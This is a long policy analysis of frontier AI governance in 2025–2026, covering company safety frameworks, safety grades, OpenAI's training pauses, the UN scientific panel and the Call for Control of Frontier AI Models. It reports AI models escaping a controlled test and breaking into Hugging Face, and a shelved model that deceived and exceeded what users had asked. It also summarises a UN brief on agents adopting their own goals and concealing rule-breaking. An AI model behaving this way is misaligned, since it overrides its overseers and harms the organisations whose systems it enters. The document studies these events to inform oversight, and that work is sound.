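Chemical and biological weapons are the clearest case for comparison, because nearly every developer worries about them. The table compares the February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | The model gives meaningful help to novices with a basic technical background in creating a known threat |
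| Higher threshold | The model significantly helps expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the work without a person |
| What the company will do | Keep its ASL-3 safeguards at the lower threshold and extend them to more uses at the higher one | Withhold release until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk; at the higher threshold, apply safeguards during development too |
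| Who decides | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | OpenAI's leaders, who can reject the advice of an internal safety group |

Anthropic and OpenAI base their thresholds on almost the same scenarios. Both put amateurs with known weapons at the lower threshold and experts with new ones at the higher. Anthropic began distinguishing novel from non-novel weapons only in 2026, after OpenAI had already drawn a similar distinction, so each company may have copied the other.

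Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says how much help is "significant" or "meaningful". Either could define it as, for instance, doubling a novice's chance of success in a laboratory trial. Their standards for sufficient protection are no more exact. OpenAI must minimise a risk "sufficiently", and Anthropic recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely.

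Some of this vagueness reflects the scientific difficulty of measuring risk. Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Even a company that had promised to act at an exact numerical threshold would have had trouble determining whether its model had reached it.

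Other vague commitments are harder to excuse. Meta promised to protect dangerous models from theft as far as was "commercially practicable", so the protection depends on what Meta is willing to pay.

The two companies agree less about hacking. OpenAI has a threshold for it, but the version of Anthropic's policy in the table does not. Williams and Freund noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had removed its references to cyber operations without explaining why. Five months later, both companies disclosed break-ins by their own models.

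### The grades for 2026

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter of 2023, grades AI companies about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and a survey of the companies, chose for themselves how to weight the indicators, and gave each company a letter grade in each area. The Institute then averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

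| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety | Signed the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
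| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | Yes |

Existential safety here means preparation for AI that could threaten human survival. Companies did better on their frameworks than on existential safety, which suggests that they find it easier to describe a process for managing danger than to show it would work on a much more capable model. Signing the Seoul commitments is also a poor predictor of a company's grade, since Mistral signed and came last, below two Chinese companies that had not signed.

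The reviewers mainly complained that the frameworks do little to bind the companies. Several lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". The reviewers wanted OpenAI's leaders to give up their power to override the internal safety group.

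They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Yet the top three companies' scores were the same as or slightly higher than in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. The indicators changed between editions, and a company can make up for a weaker promise by publishing more about its models, so the overall score is a bad measure of whether companies keep their promises.

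The Institute is a campaigning organisation, and it keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far they disagreed. Another panel might well have given Anthropic a B or a D. The findings about pause promises are more reliable, because anyone can compare the old and new documents. The reviewers considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before the break-ins and before OpenAI paused any training.

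### Late documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025, weeks after the Paris summit, Google released its new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the public. About three weeks later it published a model card, a summary of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google had described the release as experimental and said the documentation would come when the model was generally available. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

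The Seoul text does not settle the argument. The companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to report publicly on its capabilities and limitations, but they did not set a date for the report or say whether offering an "experimental" model to millions of people counts as deployment. A regulator or court would have had to decide, and the signatories had not appointed anyone to do so.

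The late card shows that a leading company was willing to let the public use a frontier model before publishing information about its safety tests, though it doesn't prove that Google tested the model late or badly. If a company can postpone its documentation by labelling a release differently, it has an obvious reason to do so.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. It had presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, but the new version no longer contains that language. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved many of the stricter ones planned for future models into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

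Anthropic's old promise was never quite as firm as it sounded, because it had an escape clause. Williams and Freund, who research AI governance, traced the clause's history. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened it in 2024 to let the company lower its own safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Many readers missed the clause, and Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic for not correcting them.

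Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, uncertain test results made it hard to persuade anyone else that a threshold had been reached. Second, politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than safety, so the government action it had hoped for had not come. Third, some of the strictest safeguards were more than any single company could put in place alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

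If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a company to pause, its staff would have a reason not to admit it. Without the threat of a forced pause, the company might assess risks more honestly.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a published report on its models' risks every three to six months and a published list of safety goals against which it grades itself. It must commission an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and also leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply.

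Anthropic also made some promises that depend on its competitors. It will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind and it cannot yet show that the model is safe. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. These promises don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are level and at least one is careless, or in which Anthropic cannot tell how its competitors compare. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information.

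Outsiders disagreed about the revision. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Williams and Freund reacted similarly at first but later viewed the revision more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would abandon when it mattered.

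Both views seem partly right. Anthropic explained its change of approach in detail, as the Seoul text requires, so it probably did not breach the commitments as written. But the 2023 policy had earned Anthropic a good deal of trust, much of it based on the part the company later removed.

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Some companies had already weakened theirs. In its February 2025 framework, Google warned that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. OpenAI reserved a similar right that April, when it also dropped persuasion from the dangers its framework covers. One critic quoted by Fortune (2025) said OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad it had updated a document that no law required. Anthropic made its promises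 openly conditional later than both companies, but its change attracted more attention because its promise had been the best known.

Legislators in several places, including California and the European Union, have since required large developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI meet these requirements with separate compliance documents, so each remains free to rewrite its voluntary framework.

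### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services (Fortune, 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the higher of the two levels in its framework.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also tightened the isolation of its test environments and set up automatic monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. When a monitor raises a top-priority alarm,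 staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only 27 days after determining that the model might be Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at that level and described stronger protections against harmful hacking. The framework lets a company proceed if it believes it has reduced a risk enough, and outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own judgement that it had.

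OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time suspending both training and evaluation of its most capable models. It did so after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During this pause it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) added that it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

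This is better evidence of commitment than any framework, because OpenAI gave up a planned product and weeks of research while its competitors carried on. Nobody outside the company could have forced it to.

The written framework deserves only part of the credit. Its Critical level helped bring about the August slowdown, since OpenAI named Astra's possible hacking ability as one of two reasons. But the reported trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it behaved, while the framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, such as help with weapons or hacking. OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

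OpenAI also had other reasons to slow down. Former researchers and departing employees were publicly warning about its models. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for GPT-6 Astra was straining OpenAI's computing capacity and that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Its announcement that it was shelving Astra's successor came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI gave up less by holding back the successor than it would have by holding back a first release. The safety concerns may still have been sincere, but these other reasons make it harder to predict what OpenAI would do if it had more to lose from a pause and fewer people were watching.

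On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case, like those nuclear operators prepare, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to use. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce such documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it called full safety cases an aspiration. Anthropic had also moved from fixed lists of safeguards towards written arguments that year, because it had found the lists too rigid. The companies seem to have learned mostly from their own experience.

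### Whether one company should stop alone

Anthropic defends conditional promises by pointing out that the danger to the public depends on every developer. Suppose two companies are level and only one is careful. If the careful one pauses for six months, the careless one releases the next model with weak safeguards and takes the customers. The careful company may also lose the advanced models and income it needs for safety research. Its pause might leave the world no safer, or even less safe. If both paused, the danger would fall, so each has reason to promise to stop if the other does. An Anthropic executive quoted by Semafor asked why the company should bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead".

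This is a serious argument, and Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real. But it holds only if the company making it is the careful one. Every leading developer can believe that about itself, and if they all do, they will all continue for the sake of safety. The argument also leaves out the indirect effects of a pause. Williams and Freund point out that a company that stopped at great cost would send a credible signal that the danger was serious, which might persuade governments to act. A report that describes a high risk but justifies releasing the model would have much less effect. They add that if Anthropic believes companies cannot solve the problem separately, it should press harder for regulation.

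OpenAI's conduct is a limited test of the argument. It paused twice without its competitors. Anthropic did not join the first pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic had argued days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and had pointed to a 186-page risk report. OpenAI still remained among the leaders, so a leading company can stop for two weeks without losing its position. A pause of six months or a year, which a really dangerous model might require, would be a much harder test.

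OpenAI does not want to rely on stopping unilaterally. Sam Altman told staff in September that he was considering a pause coordinated with competing laboratories. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers and for government measures to change incentives and make monitoring easier.

A promise to stop if others do is worth little without monitoring, because each company will tend to assume that its competitors haven't stopped and carry on. In November OpenAI began a trial that could eventually help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how staff from METR and three other outside organisations will work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. If several developers admitted the same assessors and let them publish their findings, each would have a better idea of whether the others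 had stopped.

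## The United Nations: a scientific panel, a dialogue and the call for a new institution

If a company promises to stop only if its competitors do, someone has to check on all of them, across more than one country. The United Nations is an obvious candidate because nearly every government belongs to it. Since 2025 it has set up a panel of scientists and an annual conference on AI, but neither can carry out inspections. In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission asked the UN to consider creating a body that can.

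### From a compact to two new bodies

In September 2024 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. In it they decided to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says the panel came from a recommendation by experts who had advised the secretary-general, António Guterres.

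Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on the details, which took most of a year. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution without a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, wanted help building its members' AI capacity, while the EU cared most about the panel's scientific independence. The United States let the resolution pass, although at the same meeting it was the only country to vote against a text on another subject.

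Six months later, the United States objected. When the Assembly met to appoint the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called both new bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine did so because of the Russian nominee, whom its delegate linked to a state-owned bank.

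The Compact was no more binding than the statement ministers had signed in Seoul four months earlier, but the panel it called for now exists, while the risk thresholds planned in Seoul do not. One likely reason is that the Compact named a specific body to create and left the task to an assembly that meets every year and has a permanent staff, whereas the Seoul ministers depended on the next host's interest. The panel was also much easier to agree on, because governments give up very little by letting scientists write reports, but a shared threshold might one day have obliged them to stop a company.

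### What the panel and the Dialogue may do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the rules for both bodies. Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The panel assesses existing research, publishes one summary report a year, and may add briefs on particular themes.

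The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It may therefore write that a kind of safeguard often fails, but not that governments should ban models that rely on it. Its remit excludes military AI, and the General Assembly gave it no power to demand information from a company or a government.

The Dialogue is a conference of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, at which governments, companies and others discuss AI policy. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards. Before the General Assembly reviews the Compact, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on priorities, which is the closest that either the panel or the Dialogue comes to negotiating.

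Neither the panel nor the dialogue has its own budget. The Assembly told the secretary-general to support them from existing resources and encouraged donations from states, foundations and companies. An AI developer could therefore help pay for the panel that assesses its products. Contributions must be made public, which is some protection, but a panel short of money might find it hard to refuse a large gift.

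Guterres chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to dig.watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The list in IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* includes two Americans, despite their government's objection, and one person from Saint Kitts and Nevis. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

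### Their first results

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held its first meeting in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report covers seven fields, including economics, security, human rights and child safety. The panel's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also warned that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may find it is too late to act.

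In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticized the panel for defining AI in a way that leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and expects policies based on the definition to do the same. The concern has some basis, because policymakers do copy definitions. Salvaggio traces this one from the OECD through the EU's AI Act to the UN, with developers becoming less prominent along the way. But the panel also wrote that harm comes mainly from the decisions people make when designing and deploying AI.

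About 1,500 delegates attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to the Chinese outlet National Business Daily. The Dialogue's four themes were AI's opportunities and effects, gaps in capacity between countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation.

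One speaker was Song Haitao, a panel member who runs an AI research institute in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he said that developing countries lack the means to audit AI systems and write standards, and then praised China for helping them through the UN. Xinhua is a state news agency and may have singled out the praise. Still, his remarks are a reminder that panel members keep their national ties even though they serve in a personal capacity.

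The most pointed work so far from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a brief on OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the break-in to between May and July, and the panel published an unedited version of its brief on 21 September. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), reports that a real system met three conditions that researchers had long thought could lead to a loss of control. The system had a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it.

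The panel's default interpretation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

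### How far the panel follows the climate panel

The usual model for such a body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. The General Assembly's phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" matches the IPCC's description of its own work almost word for word. Both panels review research instead of doing it, divide the work among working groups, and pair co-chairs from developed and developing countries.

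| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 195 governments, with hundreds of scientists writing each assessment | 40 individuals |
| Governments' control of the text | They approve the summary for policymakers line by line | None |
| Pace | A full assessment every five to seven years, with special reports in between | A report every year, with briefs in between |
| Where the findings go | Negotiations under a climate treaty | A conference of up to two days |

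Line-by-line approval is slow and lets governments soften findings they dislike, but governments find it awkward to disown a sentence they have approved. The AI panel gave up that advantage for speed and candour. Its press office could write that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" without asking anyone's permission. I doubt that 193 governments would have agreed to that sentence in two months, or at all. But no government has accepted it, and the United States can say that it opposed the panel from the start.

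In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for developing countries, describes a fragile balance. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. Oweke warns that scientific bodies lose authority when they get this balance wrong.

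This looks more like learning than most of the copying in AI policy does. Governments had more than 30 years' experience of the IPCC, and they dropped the part least suited to a technology that changes every few months. They could not copy the treaty that followed it. The IPCC issued its first assessment in 1990, the General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate convention that December, and governments signed it in 1992. A panel can therefore come before a treaty, but the Assembly has not opened any such negotiations since the AI panel's first report.

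### The Call of 21 September

Two things had alarmed governments by September 2026. Over the summer, several developers had disclosed that models had escaped during testing and entered other organisations' systems. In early September, people inside the companies began to warn publicly that development was moving too fast. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, seems to have found these warnings more persuasive than the break-ins. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) ("AI warnings have made Støre phone abroad") reports him saying that if three heads of arms companies had admitted to losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in. The timing fits this reading, because the first break-ins had been public for weeks before he and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal.

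The text is short. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
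3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first request is oddly addressed to companies. They can test their models voluntarily, but only a legislature can make testing mandatory, and the signatories lead governments that could propose such laws. The second request is addressed partly to the signatories themselves but has no deadline. The third asks UN members only to "explore" an institution.

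Even so, the third request was new for declarations of this kind. None of the four summits from Bletchley to New Delhi had ended with governments proposing a body with any power to verify. The Call rates low on all three measures of how law-like a text is, but its signatories asked for delegation.

They did not all describe the request in the same way. Stubb, like the English text, spoke of calling states together when AI crosses certain thresholds. For Norwegian readers, a fact box in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) described a body that would summon states that cross the limits. Governments would need to know whether they were getting a meeting or something closer to a court.

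The first signatories were the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The Call remains open to other leaders.

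The signatories extend beyond rich democracies and include five of the ten founding members of the network of AI safety institutes. But the United States and China, where developers train nearly all the most capable models, did not sign. Nor did Britain, France, Japan or India. British and French ministers spoke in favour of international rules that same week, so their governments probably did not oppose the idea. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said he wanted to broker a global agreement when Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. That may have made him reluctant to sign a text that the American government disliked.

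Norwegian critics quickly called the appeal toothless. Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* ("Harsh criticism of Støre's AI appeal"), quoted the law professor Malcolm Langford, who pointed out that it contained no treaty, obligation or sanctions and called it a promise to want to make rules. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI, said that a prime minister's signature does not control what an American company develops, though he allowed that such appeals might help in the long run. Støre accepted that the United States and China would have to take part. When a radio presenter asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes, he more or less conceded the critics' point, replying that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool it had.

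That answer is reasonable for Norway, which has fewer than six million people and no frontier developer. It is less convincing for the signatories as a group, because they include the European Commission and Germany. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded to the week's speeches by proposing measures governments could adopt without a new institution. He wanted each country to license developers, make them liable for harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. One small country that did this might lose access to good models. A company would find it much harder to abandon twenty countries and the EU acting together, but the Call's signatories did not commit to trying this.

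### The Security Council meets the chief executives

On 23 September, two days after the Call, France convened a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council on AI and international security. Four guests addressed it: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had broken into. *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an AP report carried by AsiaOne, quotes Altman telling the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei said that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if people managed it badly.

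Their proposals, as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), overlapped a good deal:

- Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities. He also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them aligned, monitored and safe.
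- Amodei wanted to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify what they can do.
- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting mechanism, and international agreements to promote systems that are safe by design.

The heads of an industry rarely ask the Security Council for rules. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took their testimony as proof that governments could not leave safety to the companies. A more suspicious reading is that they risked little by asking, since the United States can veto any Council resolution and had already made its opposition clear. OpenAI had also been free to apply Altman's standard three weeks earlier, when it released GPT-6 Astra on its own judgement that the safeguards were good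 enough. The executives may well have meant what they said, but their companies' response to national bills that would bind them is a better test of that than their testimony.

The governments also disagreed about whether to have global rules on AI at all. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure". The day before, President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In February the American delegate had urged the UN to stick to core missions such as peace and security. The Council is responsible for peace and security, but the United States still objected when France brought AI there, so it objects to global rules on AI and not only to the choice of forum.

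China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against forming a "clique" that forces others to take sides, criticised unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony", and recommended open-source models, a field Chinese companies lead. Russia's deputy ambassador, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting, wanted each state to decide its own controls and insisted on consensus in any dialogue between governments.

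### What the proposed institution would need

The Call's signatories wanted one institution to do three jobs, and these differ greatly in how much cooperation they require.

Setting standards is the easiest task. Experts from willing countries could write them, and the network of AI safety institutes already publishes guidance on testing. Developers would have a reason to follow the standards if large markets such as the EU required it, whatever the US and Chinese governments thought.

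The institution would need a way to decide when to convene states. Suppose it had existed in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. It would have needed an agreed threshold for calling a meeting, which does not exist, and it would have needed OpenAI to share its conclusion. Ministers would then have had at most 27 days to meet, understand the test results and agree on a response before the company released the model.

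Verifying the plan depends entirely on the two absent powers. To check what a developer has built, inspectors need access to the model, and perhaps to the data centre and training records. Most of these are in the United States or China. The White House made a short-lived request that autumn to keep new models from British testers, so it seems unlikely to admit inspectors from a body that also answers to China and Russia.

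There are three legal routes to such a body. The General Assembly could create it by a vote, as it created the panel, and the February result suggests that it could do so over American objections. But the Assembly could not oblige a company in California to give the new body access. The Security Council can impose binding duties on every state, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. A treaty, like the one that founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, would bind only the countries that joined.

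### China's own proposal

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, and officials suggested the city for its headquarters. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea again at a summit of Pacific economies that autumn. China said the organisation would help countries cooperate on developing AI, narrow the gap between rich and poor, and bring their rules and standards closer together.

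This overlaps with the Call on standards and on access for poorer countries. It has much less to do with verification, the part of the Call that would constrain a developer. It matches what China has asked of the UN. When the Assembly appointed the scientific panel, the Chinese delegate wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Developing countries have good reasons to want the same, and an organisation that offers them training and computing power may attract more members than one that offers inspections.

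Two institutions could divide the work, with one spreading the technology and the other monitoring the most dangerous models, but they could also become rival blocs. The United States is unlikely to join a body based in Shanghai, and China has reason to regard any body designed by Western governments as the clique Fu described. US-China relations were already getting worse before September, judging by the title of a July Brookings briefing paper, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

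China's objection looks easier to meet than the American one. China has backed the UN panel, and its ambassador complained about exclusive groups, not about global rules as such. An institution open to all UN members would answer part of that complaint. But the ambassador did not offer to let foreigners examine Chinese models, and without that offer the American government would have a strong argument for refusing too.

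### What has followed

Governments took up the subject again outside the UN in November. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which the Dutch government published on 10 November, they declared that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks of frontier models alone.

The next opportunity inside the UN is the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel will present its next annual report there, and the co-chairs' consultations could put the proposed institution on a list of priorities. The review of the Global Digital Compact follows in the Assembly session that begins that September. Governments could use the review to strengthen the panel and the Dialogue, but under the 2025 resolution they may also reconsider whether to continue them. Guterres, who has argued for both bodies from the beginning, leaves office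 at the end of December 2026.

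## Three pledges of autumn 2026

Between 29 September and 4 December 2026, leading AI companies backed three texts on safety: an accord with President Trump at the White House, a declaration with nine governments in Paris, and a set of principles launched by King Charles at Buckingham Palace. All three followed the summer's disclosures of break-ins by AI models, and none is law. The companies' promises vary considerably between the texts, and it is doubtful whether they promised anything by backing the King's principles.

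### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump had lunch with technology executives, then led them outside and took reporters' questions. That evening he posted the accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on his social network. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which made promises to the White House in 2023, did not sign.

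The break-ins were the main trigger, but Trump also had to consider the midterm elections, which were five weeks away. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from earlier that month in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Many communities were also angry about new data centres, and Trump said at the same press conference that the companies would make large contributions to those communities.

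Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes much of the text. Each company promised to:

1. run "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release;
2. empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent "external auditor or evaluator" assess the controls as well;
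4. give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this and receiving the reports.

The controls are also supposed to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", an obvious response to the summer's incidents. In 2023 the companies promised to test for dangerous abilities, which is different from preventing a model from using them on its own initiative. The new clause could mean that any further break-in breaches the accord, or only that a company must try to prevent one, and the signatories appointed nobody to decide which.

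The four steps closely resemble the way large companies check their accounts. A listed company has controls over its money, internal auditors who test those controls, an outside accounting firm, and a board committee that hears from both. Directors and lawyers already know how to run such a system, which should make the accord easier to carry out. But the outside firm that audits an American company's accounts follows published standards, a public body inspects its work, and shareholders can read its opinion. The accord creates similar roles without these safeguards, and an AI auditor will report to a board committee at the company that hired it.

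Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Five of the six signatories, all except SpaceX, had agreed in 2023 to let outside experts test their models, and OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Neither description changes its legal status. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

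The companies may still have reason to fear breaking the pledge. Days earlier, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's testers. No law required the companies to comply, but the testers lost access for 17 days. This shows that an American president can influence these companies even when compliance is voluntary. But he can use that influence for purposes unrelated to safety, or not use it, and the companies have other ways to keep his goodwill. In 2025 Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump.

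The accord might also be enforced through American consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might include a company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it. Duball observed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Commission.

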